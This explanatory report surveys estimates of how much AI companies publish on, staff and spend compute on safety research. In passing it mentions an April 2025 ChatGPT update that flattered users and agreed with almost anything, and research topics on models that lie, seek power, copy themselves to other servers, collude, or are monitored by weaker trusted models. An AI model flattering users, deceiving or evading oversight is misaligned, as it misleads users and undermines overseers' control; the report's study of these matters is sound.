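The study's data allow a rough estimate of the share among safety papers alone. The study reports the percentage of papers on each subject that count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those percentages to the companies' papers gives about 32 safety papers on the eight subjects, or 12% of their 255. The same calculation gives about 19% for universities. Both estimates assume that the percentages, which cover the two groups together, also hold for each group separately.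 The companies' share is still lower than the universities' on this measure, but it is three times the figure in the headline.

*Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts* (Oh, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 54,628 AI papers from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 16.8% dealt with trustworthiness, reliability or security, and nearly all of those were about algorithms and their implementation. None dealt in any depth with keeping an organisation's essential work going when its AI systems are under attack or failing. The National Security Agency funded the study, which recommends a method for filling this gap, but its finding doesn't depend on the eight word lists.

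### Why citations favour the companies

The universities published more safety papers than the companies, but the companies' papers were cited far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than each of the universities.

The same is true of generative AI as a whole. The companies' papers had 119,845 adjusted citations, an average of 78 each, and the universities' had 78,858, an average of 22. OpenAI's papers averaged 278. Farber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, had criticised an earlier study for counting companies' papers without looking at their citations, a method that would miss these large differences.

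But a citation total can depend heavily on a few papers. The data omit the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's research (8,127). Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. The number of safety papers would not change, because the data already include an earlier version with no citations recorded.

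Citations are therefore a better measure of whose work other researchers use than of how much of an institution's research is on safety. They also mix different kinds of use, since someone who cites a company's alignment paper may be building on its safety findings or only noting which model they used in an experiment.

Strauss and colleagues also estimated that, after accounting for topic, a company paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1% could reach around 9%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. The 9% presumably applies to particular topics. It can't be the average for all company papers, because the top 1% of the 9,439 papers is only 94, which would be 3.7% of the companies' 2,540 papers even if companies had written all 94.

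### How solid is the companies' lead?

The study's largest weakness is that the researchers did not collect papers the same way for every company. They counted everything on Anthropic's and OpenAI's research pages as generative AI, including blog posts, while papers from the other institutions had to match the search terms. OpenAI's early research on robots or games would add to the total and so lower the safety share. Blog posts about safety would raise the share, and the study has no equivalent posts from universities.

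Anthropic and OpenAI together have only 126 adjusted papers, but they could account for much of the companies' lead. If half of those papers were about safety, the share for the other three companies would be 13.7%. If two-thirds were, it would be about 12%, the same as for the universities.

Meta's 64 papers are probably a serious undercount, because the researchers did not collect papers from the company's website. ETO lists 1,746 AI articles from Meta for 2019 to 2024. That figure covers all kinds of AI and counts shared papers in full, but the difference is still very large. If the study missed the equivalent of 300 Meta papers, 5% of them about safety, adding them would lower the companies' share from 16.7% to 14.8%.

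The search terms may also have added irrelevant papers to the universities' total. A "transformer" is also a piece of electrical equipment, and "GPT" is also an abbreviation for a liver enzyme, so papers from engineering and medical departments could match. This would make the universities' safety share look too low. But to explain the whole difference, about 27% of their papers would have to be irrelevant, which seems unlikely.

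OpenAlex has other gaps that affect both groups:

- **Missing preprints.** Miura (2025), a user of the database, calculated that it lacked about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021. If the same papers were missing when Strauss and colleagues collected their data, the study gives too little weight to its first two years.
- **Missing institutions.** COMET's *Enrichment Project Hub*, the page of a project to improve research records, warns that errors in reading PDFs leave some preprints with wrong or missing affiliations. A search by institution wouldn't find them. COMET has since produced affiliation data for all of arXiv up to December 2025, as Price (2026), in *Project Results From COMET*, reported, so a new version of the study could avoid much of this problem.
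- **Very long author lists.** According to *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, a post by another user, OpenAlex doesn't index affiliations after the first 100 authors. Companies' reports on major models can have far more authors than that, so fractional authorship may give them the wrong credit.
- **Faulty abstracts.** Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, found that 12% of a sample of journal abstracts were incomplete or not abstracts at all, though only about 6% of those from 2020 to 2025 were. A classifier that reads a cookie notice instead of an abstract will probably miss a safety paper. Strauss and colleagues filled in many missing abstracts from other sources, and there is no obvious reason why faulty ones would be much more common for one group.

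Together, these problems make the difference of four or five percentage points too uncertain to interpret closely. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that safety, broadly defined, made up at least roughly as large a share of these companies' published research on generative AI as it did at leading universities.

### Commercial incentives and existential risk

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics partly to commercial incentives. Alignment and testing make a product more useful and easier to sell. Research on the harm a product does after release could put off customers, attract regulators or help people who are suing the company. The researchers point to lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers.

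They also blame a concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. People with this concern tend to think the danger comes from the model itself, because it might one day act on its own, so they study the model before release instead of the business that sells it. The researchers say these ideas spread through the companies and later reached universities via centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

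Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't separate them, because either would lead to many papers on alignment and few on advertising or addiction. The data cover topics, dates, institutions and citations, but not why researchers chose their projects. The abstract of the 2026 version nevertheless states that attention to issues such as bias waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence", which is more than a count of papers can support.

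The comparison with universities is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers touched on the eight subjects. Strauss and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that outside researchers can rarely see companies' records of how people use their products and where those products fail. A lack of data might therefore explain why universities neglect deployed systems, even if companies neglect them because they lack a motive. Companies may also do this research without publishing it.

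A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish motives even for a single event. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific tests for this behaviour in deployment. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the update an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people engaged. Strauss replied in the AI Disclosures Project's summary that competition for market share had pushed the company to release the update despite conflicting test results. Both could be right, since a company can rush a product without intending to make it addictive.

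Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share records of how high-risk systems are used, while protecting users' privacy, to make more research on deployed systems possible. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would need some legal protection because the records could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Sharing the records would directly address the universities' lack of data, whichever explanation of the companies' priorities is correct.

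## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish

The company average that Strauss and colleagues calculated mostly reflects Google's research, so it is a poor guide to Anthropic or OpenAI. Two other studies covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI separately. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, listed the three companies' safety papers but didn't count their other papers. In January 2026 Lennart Finke estimated each company's safety share from the titles of the publications on its website.

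### Eighty safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for safety research that companies would do anyway, so they were more interested in which topics the companies studied than in how much they published overall.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" counts research on "safe AI development", meaning work that makes AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. This is slightly narrower than frontier safety because it leaves out fixes for systems already in use, technical tools for regulators, and the use of AI to strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks.

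A paper qualified if it was on one of the companies' websites or if its first author worked at one of them. The researchers went through the websites by hand. They also wrote a program to find arXiv papers with particular safety terms in the title, then checked the results themselves. They put each of the 80 papers they found in the category that fitted it best:

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Papers |
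|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training chatbots on people's preferences; having two AI systems debate before a human judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing whether a model could design a weapon or copy itself to another server | 9 |
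| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring whether a model tries to gain money or influence | 3 |
| Honest AI | Detecting when a model is lying | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems with a mathematical proof that the risk is low | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Making a model deceptive on purpose in order to study it | 1 |
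| Multi-agent safety | Preventing AI systems from colluding with one another | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Using a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger model's code | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the companies' 80 safety papers, or 63%. The study gives no total for all their research, so it can't be used to calculate what share of that research is about safety.

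A total from another study would not solve this. The total Strauss and colleagues used covers different years, includes only generative AI and splits the credit for shared papers. A matching total would need to include every research paper on the three websites and every arXiv paper with a first author at one of the companies, whatever its subject. COMET's affiliation data for arXiv should now make this count possible.

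### Topics that companies might neglect

Companies don't publish all their safety research. They may withhold some work on robustness because describing a defence can help attackers get around it, so the topic may be less neglected than its ten papers suggest. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what companies would gain from each kind of research: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulations or a more useful product.

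Human feedback, at least in its simpler forms, does well on all three counts. It quickly makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Debate and other untested methods for supervising very capable systems are in the same category, but the researchers expected companies to put less effort into them.

They named three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study:

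- **Model organisms.** News that a company had built a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also help someone show in court that the company knew its products might be unsafe.
- **Multi-agent safety.** When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company is under less pressure to prevent it.
- **Safety by design.** Alternatives to today's methods are long-term bets that are unlikely to improve current products.

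Control had no papers either, but the researchers left it off this list, which implies they expected companies to become more interested in it. They also warned against relying on the counts alone, because companies have a reason to design safety evaluations their own models will pass. Outside work on evaluations would therefore be valuable however many papers the companies publish.

The prediction about model organisms now looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers to work on several safety topics, including model organisms. It has also published an open-source replication of a model organism.

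### Papers the search missed

The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reported 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues later found that errors in their code had excluded relevant arXiv papers. They finished a corrected version with 80 papers in September 2024, so the original had missed about a quarter of them. The correction didn't change which three topics they considered neglected.

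One sentence in the corrected version seems to be left over from the original. It credits Anthropic with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, although that category now has 19.

Some papers were outside the scope of the search, so correcting the code could not recover them. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the list omitted about half of DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. He named three missing papers and two blog posts, which he considered as good as some Anthropic research updates on the list. He also named two papers that would qualify if the study defined interpretability as broadly as it defined human feedback. He thought the human-feedback category included almost any paper on adjusting a trained model that mentioned alignment.

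Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website didn't link to them. He declined to add them because adding papers for DeepMind alone would have been inconsistent. As for the blog posts, the study had included Anthropic's updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and Delaney preferred to follow each company's usage.

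That is a reasonable way to avoid favouring a company on purpose, but the same search can still find a larger share of one company's papers than of another's. Anthropic seems to have written 12 to 14 of the 19 interpretability papers, which leaves five to seven for DeepMind and OpenAI. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would bring those two companies' combined total to 12 to 14, the same range as Anthropic's. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the amount of interpretability research might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that all companies share, but the missing papers make that explanation less convincing.

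Conmy's estimate implies a recall of about 50% for one company's work on one topic. If recall had been that low across all companies and topics, the companies would have published about 160 safety papers. Recall was probably higher for topics whose papers tend to have more descriptive titles.

The zero for multi-agent safety is also misleading. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate, and it has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. According to the study, the search missed some of this work because the first author was at another institution, DeepMind's website had no link to the paper, or the title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained no safety terms.

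### An updated list

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, used the IAPS list as a starting point for his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*. He was more selective and focused on existential risk. He had planned to ask safety researchers to score each paper, to compare quality as well as quantity, but dropped the plan because he expected trouble finding scorers. He also warned that the list was unreliable, that he had mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers, and that smaller companies deserved more credit for the same output.

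The Future of Life Institute has since extended the list to 31 May 2026. Its version covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. It excludes model cards, papers on hallucinations and research that is mainly about capabilities.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
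| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 |

Meta has nine entries and Alibaba four. The other four companies in the index (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) have none.

Anthropic's increase from seven publications to 20 is probably too large to be chance alone, but DeepMind's decrease from 13 to nine could easily be chance. Stein-Perlman's own entries stop in July 2025, however. The institute's staff chose the later ones, and even a small difference in how they chose could affect the trend. Anthropic leads in this count, but Google DeepMind had the most safety papers at the three large machine-learning conferences.

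Like the IAPS study, this list has no total to divide by.

### Finke's estimate of the share

*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* does include a total for each company. Finke wanted to know whether the companies' publications matched their reputations in the AI safety community, where people generally rank Anthropic above DeepMind and OpenAI. Finke used every post on the OpenAI and Anthropic research blogs and every paper in DeepMind's online index, which starts in 2023:

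| Company | Publications | Period | Average per year | Trend in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | 17 | Falling |
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | 6 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | 78 | Low, rising slightly |

Finke used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1, so each publication counted either fully as safety or not at all.

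Rounding can distort the result when titles are ambiguous. If the model gave each of ten posts a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be four safety posts, but rounding would give none. Adding up the probabilities would have avoided this if the model's estimates were well calibrated.

Many titles are ambiguous. Someone unfamiliar with Anthropic's safety research would learn almost nothing about its subject from titles such as "Putting up Bumpers" and "Subliminal Learning". Abstracts or opening paragraphs would have helped the model classify the work. Finke doesn't report the model's precision or recall, but did publish its classifications after a reader asked for them.

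Finally, Finke fitted a curve made of joined straight segments to each company's results. The curve's height at any date is the estimated probability that a publication from that time is about safety. Each segment is fitted to publications from before and after a given date, so the curve is less erratic than yearly percentages, but it also smooths over sudden changes, such as a new team starting to publish.

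Finke called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. He concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. He also offered a less critical explanation: Anthropic may have kept doing the same proportion of safety research while the people working on products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

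The safety share may have fallen even though the Future of Life Institute's count increased. Anthropic's safety publications rose 2.9-fold between 2023 and 2025, so if its total output grew faster than that, its safety share fell.

The two sources also allow a rough estimate of DeepMind's share. The institute's list has 33 DeepMind publications from 2023 to 2025, and Finke found 233 in DeepMind's index for the same years:

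33 ÷ 233 ≈ 14%.

Some of the 33 may not be in the index, which would make 14% too high as a share of the index. The institute's selective definition, however, lowers the figure. The same calculation would be misleading for Anthropic and OpenAI because Finke's totals for them include earlier years.

### Anthropic's other blog

Finke posted the analysis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and readers soon found problems with it. One pointed out that *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, which has many safety posts that aren't on the main page. The reader listed 15 examples, one of which announced a fellowship programme. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version but doesn't appear to have published one.

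This omission matters a great deal for the trend because nearly all the listed posts date from 2025, the end of the period. As a hypothetical example, suppose the safety share of posts on Anthropic's main page fell from half in 2023 to 10 out of 30, or 33%, in 2025. Adding 12 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the 2025 share to 22 out of 42, or 52%, and the decline would disappear. There are enough missing posts to have an effect of this size on the share for a company that averages 17 posts a year.

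Finke's data can't show whether safety research has become a smaller part of what Anthropic publishes, because the decline on the main page may only reflect safety researchers starting to post elsewhere.

### DeepMind's research on science

Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does far more research unrelated to its Gemini language models than the other two companies do, including a lot of work on science. Counting these papers lowers DeepMind's safety share. If 30 of the 233 papers were about safety and 100 were about science and other applications, leaving out those 100 would raise the safety share from 13% to 23%.

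Finke had already noticed that much of DeepMind's work was about applications, and asked whether removing research unrelated to language models would solve the problem. The reader thought it would not, because companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months.

DeepMind's science papers should be included in the total if the question is how the company divides all its published research. It makes more sense to leave them out when measuring how much attention safety gets alongside the development of language models. Comparisons between companies also work better without them, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish little of this kind.

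Finke also said that DeepMind safety researchers he knew seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If this informal impression is accurate, DeepMind's safety share would be somewhat higher without limits on publishing.

### Blog posts and papers are different units

Finke thought the analysis's biggest fault was that it treated every publication as equal. DeepMind's index lists ordinary research papers, many of which would never get a post on the company's front page. OpenAI also seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke therefore advised readers not to make too much of the difference between DeepMind and the other two companies, and thought DeepMind's figure was the best guide of the three to how researchers spend their time.

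A selective blog can give a misleading safety share even if every label is correct. Safety projects often interest the public, so a company that posts mainly about projects with public interest will have a higher share than one that does the same research and lists all of it.

The same problem affected the IAPS study, which counted Anthropic's research updates but not DeepMind's blog posts. Letting each company decide what counts as a paper is simple, but it raises the count for a company that uses the word loosely.

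Finke suggested that a better version would use preprints instead of blog posts and perhaps give more weight to papers with more authors. Using preprints would make the companies easier to compare, and would make it possible to include companies without a well-organised list of publications. But counting only preprints would leave out some useful research that companies publish only as blog posts, code or data, which the Future of Life Institute tries to include.

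Author counts are a rough measure of effort. For example, if a company published one safety paper with 40 authors and four other papers with ten authors each, its safety share would be 20% by papers and 50% by authors. But a report on a new model can list hundreds of people, so one report could have more authors than a year's safety papers combined. Anyone using this method would need to cap the weight of each paper or analyse such reports separately.

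None of these adjustments would account for quality. In the discussion of the IAPS study, one reader inferred from the small number of company papers that most safety research happens outside the companies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to settle the question, although he thought outside research had probably contributed more to safety. Stein-Perlman agreed that counting was crude, but considered it the best method available at the time, apart from asking friends for their impressions.

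### What 17 posts a year can show

Finke collected every post on the pages he searched, so in one sense there is no sampling error. If nine of a company's 17 posts in a year were about safety, the safety share was 53%. But Finke wanted to measure the companies' underlying priorities, and a small number of posts is a noisy measure of those. A delayed project or a researcher on leave could easily move two or three posts from one year to the next.

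A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying shares that are reasonably consistent with the data. When the observed share is one half, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, puts the limits at

50% ± 98% ÷ √(*n* + 3.84),

where *n* is the number of posts. For 17 posts, this gives 50% ± 21.5%, or roughly 29% to 71%. Here are the intervals for the three companies, assuming for the sake of comparison that half of each one's publications are about safety:

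| Company | Average year | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19–81% (6 posts) | 38–62% (59 posts) |
| Anthropic | 29–71% (17 posts) | 40–60% (86 posts) |
| Google DeepMind | 39–61% (78 papers) | 44–56% (233 papers) |

Comparing two years is even harder because both figures are uncertain. If Anthropic's safety posts fell from 12 out of 17 in one year to 7 out of 17 in another, the safety share would drop from 71% to 41%, but chance alone could produce a drop this large.

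Finke's curves use all the posts at once, so they can detect smaller changes than a comparison of two years. As a rough guide, a difference of more than about 21 percentage points between Anthropic's first 43 posts and its last 43 would be unlikely to be due to chance. A large, steady decline over five years could therefore be statistically convincing, though the data would still exclude the alignment blog.

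In the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke added that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap. Intervals that overlap a lot are weak evidence of a difference, but intervals that only just touch are fairly strong evidence. If two 90% intervals just touch and are equally wide, a difference at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the underlying shares were the same.

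All these calculations assume that posts are independent, but companies often publish several posts about one project or when they release a new model. If Anthropic's 17 posts came from ten separate projects, the interval for the year would widen to about 24–76%.

A researcher would need about 92 independent publications a year to measure a share of one half to within ten percentage points. DeepMind's index lists close to that many. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the researcher would have to combine the main research pages with preprints and any separate blogs, and count each project only once.

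## Staff, money and computing devoted to safety

Anthropic and OpenAI publish too few separate projects a year for outsiders to learn much from the share that is about safety. The alternative is to measure the share of staff, money or computing devoted to safety, which also covers unpublished work and reflects the size of each project. But these data are much harder to get than lists of papers, so outsiders have to estimate them or rely on what companies choose to disclose.

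### Head counts

The most detailed count of people working in AI safety dates from 2025. It found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in governance and policy, according to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's count for 2022 was 300 technical researchers and 100 others.

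The author searched the web for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on it. The estimates for technical safety researchers are 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. These 90 people make up about 15% of the 620 on the technical list. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50.

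This count covers only people at organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out university researchers who mostly study language models but sometimes write a safety paper. There seem to be many of them. In the conference tracker's data, only 16% of the safety papers from 2026 had a confirmed link to a listed safety organisation or funder. *Safety Research & Resources* also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once researchers at universities and large companies are included.

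Individual entries can be much too low or too high. The list has ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a staff member counted about 18. It has 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the staff worked on relevant subjects. One organisation appears twice, once with ten people and once with 40.

The growth rate is also uncertain. The technical total doubled between the two counts, which implies growth of about 27% a year, but a curve fitted to the 2025 data alone gives 21%. Better searching probably explains part of the difference. The 2025 data include more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2022 data had fewer than 50 for that year, so the second count evidently included groups that the first had missed.

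Calculating safety's share of AI research effort from a head count requires the total number of AI researchers, which depends heavily on who is included. In a hypothetical example, if 60,000 people worldwide develop new AI methods, 600 safety researchers are 1% of them. If the total also includes engineers who apply existing methods and comes to 300,000, the share falls to 0.2%. Part-time work also has to be counted the same way in the safety figure and the total.

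The safety share is in principle easier to measure at a single company, because safety staff can be compared with the total research staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, which is consistent with the 90 on the 2025 list but also with three times as many.

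Company figures also go out of date quickly. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including cofounder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI after the heads of its long-term safety team resigned that May. Eight departures would more than halve a staff of 15 technical safety researchers.

### Spending

Estimates of spending are much less reliable. Longterm Wiki, in a summary written by a language model, puts funding for safety research at $150–400 million a year and the ratio of safety to capabilities funding at 1 to 10,000. These two figures are hard to believe together, because they imply capabilities research costs $1.5–4 trillion a year.

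For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Reaching the total implied by the wiki's ratio would take between 38 and 100 companies spending at that rate, and much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers.

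Anthropic's total could be used to calculate the share of money that goes to safety, but the amount spent on safety is harder to find. Companies buy chips and data centres that many projects take turns using. Gan quotes Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public, in which the company called its computing "a single, fungible pool". The company directs this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Finding how much of a chip bill went to safety therefore requires a record of which projects used the chips and for how long.

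Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company's legal duties as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty could justify safety spending that doesn't pay for itself, but it doesn't require any particular amount.

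A lack of cash probably does not limit safety research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Computing is scarcer. Gan reports that demand for it has historically exceeded Anthropic's supply, so customers or other researchers would probably have used the chips that a safety team uses. How a company divides its computing is therefore better evidence of its priorities than how it divides its money alone.

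### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The words "to date" tie the pledge to what OpenAI had in 2023. For example, if the company had 100,000 chips then and promised 20,000, it could keep its promise in full with 2% of its computing once it had a million chips. Press reports tended to shorten the pledge to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which sounds like an amount that would grow with the company.

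Even so, the team apparently never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, as Kahn (2024) reported that May in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing people familiar with the team's work. Quartz's summary of the report added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget had never come close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions. It had disbanded the team the week before, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

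Tech Brew later relayed a more specific figure from the New Yorker, which reported that the team got only around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. How far this fell short depends on what the pledge meant. If OpenAI had promised to set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips throughout the four years, and the figure refers to the same chips, the team got a tenth of its allocation or less. If the 20% was a total to use up at any time before mid-2027, steady use over the team's ten months would have come to

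20% × 10 ÷ 48 ≈ 4%,

and the team got between a quarter and a half of that. On the second reading, OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing later. The refused requests are stronger evidence against the company than the percentage, because they suggest that the team wanted more computing at the time and could have used it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its computing needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is separate from the company's 20% pledge and does not measure safety research, because monitoring is a safeguard on systems that are already running. A 20% addition would make monitoring about 17% of total computing, since it would account for 20 of every 120 units used.

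### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company included computing because it shows where developers focus their efforts and is one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify.

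The 6% is probably a low estimate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also left out the computing that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that check how people use its models. But the 6% is a share of only the computing used for research and development. If that were half of Anthropic's computing, safety research would use 3% of the total.

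News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. The first interpretation would suggest that AI systems doing research at Anthropic devote twice as large a share of their computing to safety as the company as a whole does. Under the second, the figure doesn't measure safety work.

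One week is a short period to measure, because a big training run could push the safety share down for weeks. Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes and plans to let independent evaluators check them. Comparing companies would also require a common method, which doesn't exist yet.

The 6% figure also provides a rough check on the wiki's spending total. If research and development took half of Anthropic's $10 billion computing budget for the third quarter, safety's share would be about $300 million, or $1.2 billion a year, three times the top of the wiki's range for the entire field. Safety computing at Anthropic would still exceed the top of that range, $400 million a year, if research took only slightly more than about 17% of the company's computing budget. Gan found that, in one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving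 paying customers. The wiki's total therefore either leaves out most of what companies spend or is badly out of date.

### Audited figures

In November 2026, Lifland proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their computing and have auditors check the reports, as a first step toward slowing AI development. Auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no hidden computing. Without the second check, a company could move its capabilities research to hidden chips and report a high safety share for the rest.

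*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Each company would log every computing job, and AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into categories. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those not classified as capabilities research, so that readers could judge whether they were classified correctly.

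Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |

If all the "other research" is about safety, the company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its total computing, 5.9% of its research computing (4 out of 68), or 8% of its total computing if the classifiers also count as safety.

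The proposal's rules also give only a minimum for safety's share, because Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise consider it better to label harmless work as capabilities than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. This is sensible for a limit on capabilities research, since companies would try to relabel projects to get around it.

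Accuracy could also be a problem. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error would be small enough to check whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but too large to check whether safety research had risen from 4% to 6%.

### Three shares in one company

IT之家 reports another of Anthropic's caveats, that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the computing share doesn't represent the company's whole effort. The staff and computing shares can differ substantially. For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each, with 150 of them (15%) working on safety, and spend $5 billion a year on computing for research, with 6% of that going to safety.

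| Input | Total | Safety | Effort share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Computing | $5 billion | $300 million | 6% |
| Money (salaries and computing) | $6 billion | $450 million | 7.5% |

The money share is close to the computing share because computing makes up five-sixths of the budget. If the company spends another $5 billion on training a larger model and changes nothing else, the computing share falls to 3% and the money share to 4.1%, even though safety researchers have the same staff and chips as before. The staff share stays at 15%. Changes like this are realistic, since Anthropic's computing budget is growing about fourfold a year.

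If safety teams have a much larger share of a company's staff than of its computing, they may not need many chips, for example because they study small models or write theory. Or they may need more than the company will give them, as the Superalignment team apparently did. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of how much computing safety teams requested as well as how much they received.

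### The call for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that, unlike capabilities problems, many safety problems can't be solved just by training bigger models with more computing. These problems probably won't disappear as AI improves, so they need research of their own. Because few people had worked on many of them, more research might make quick progress.

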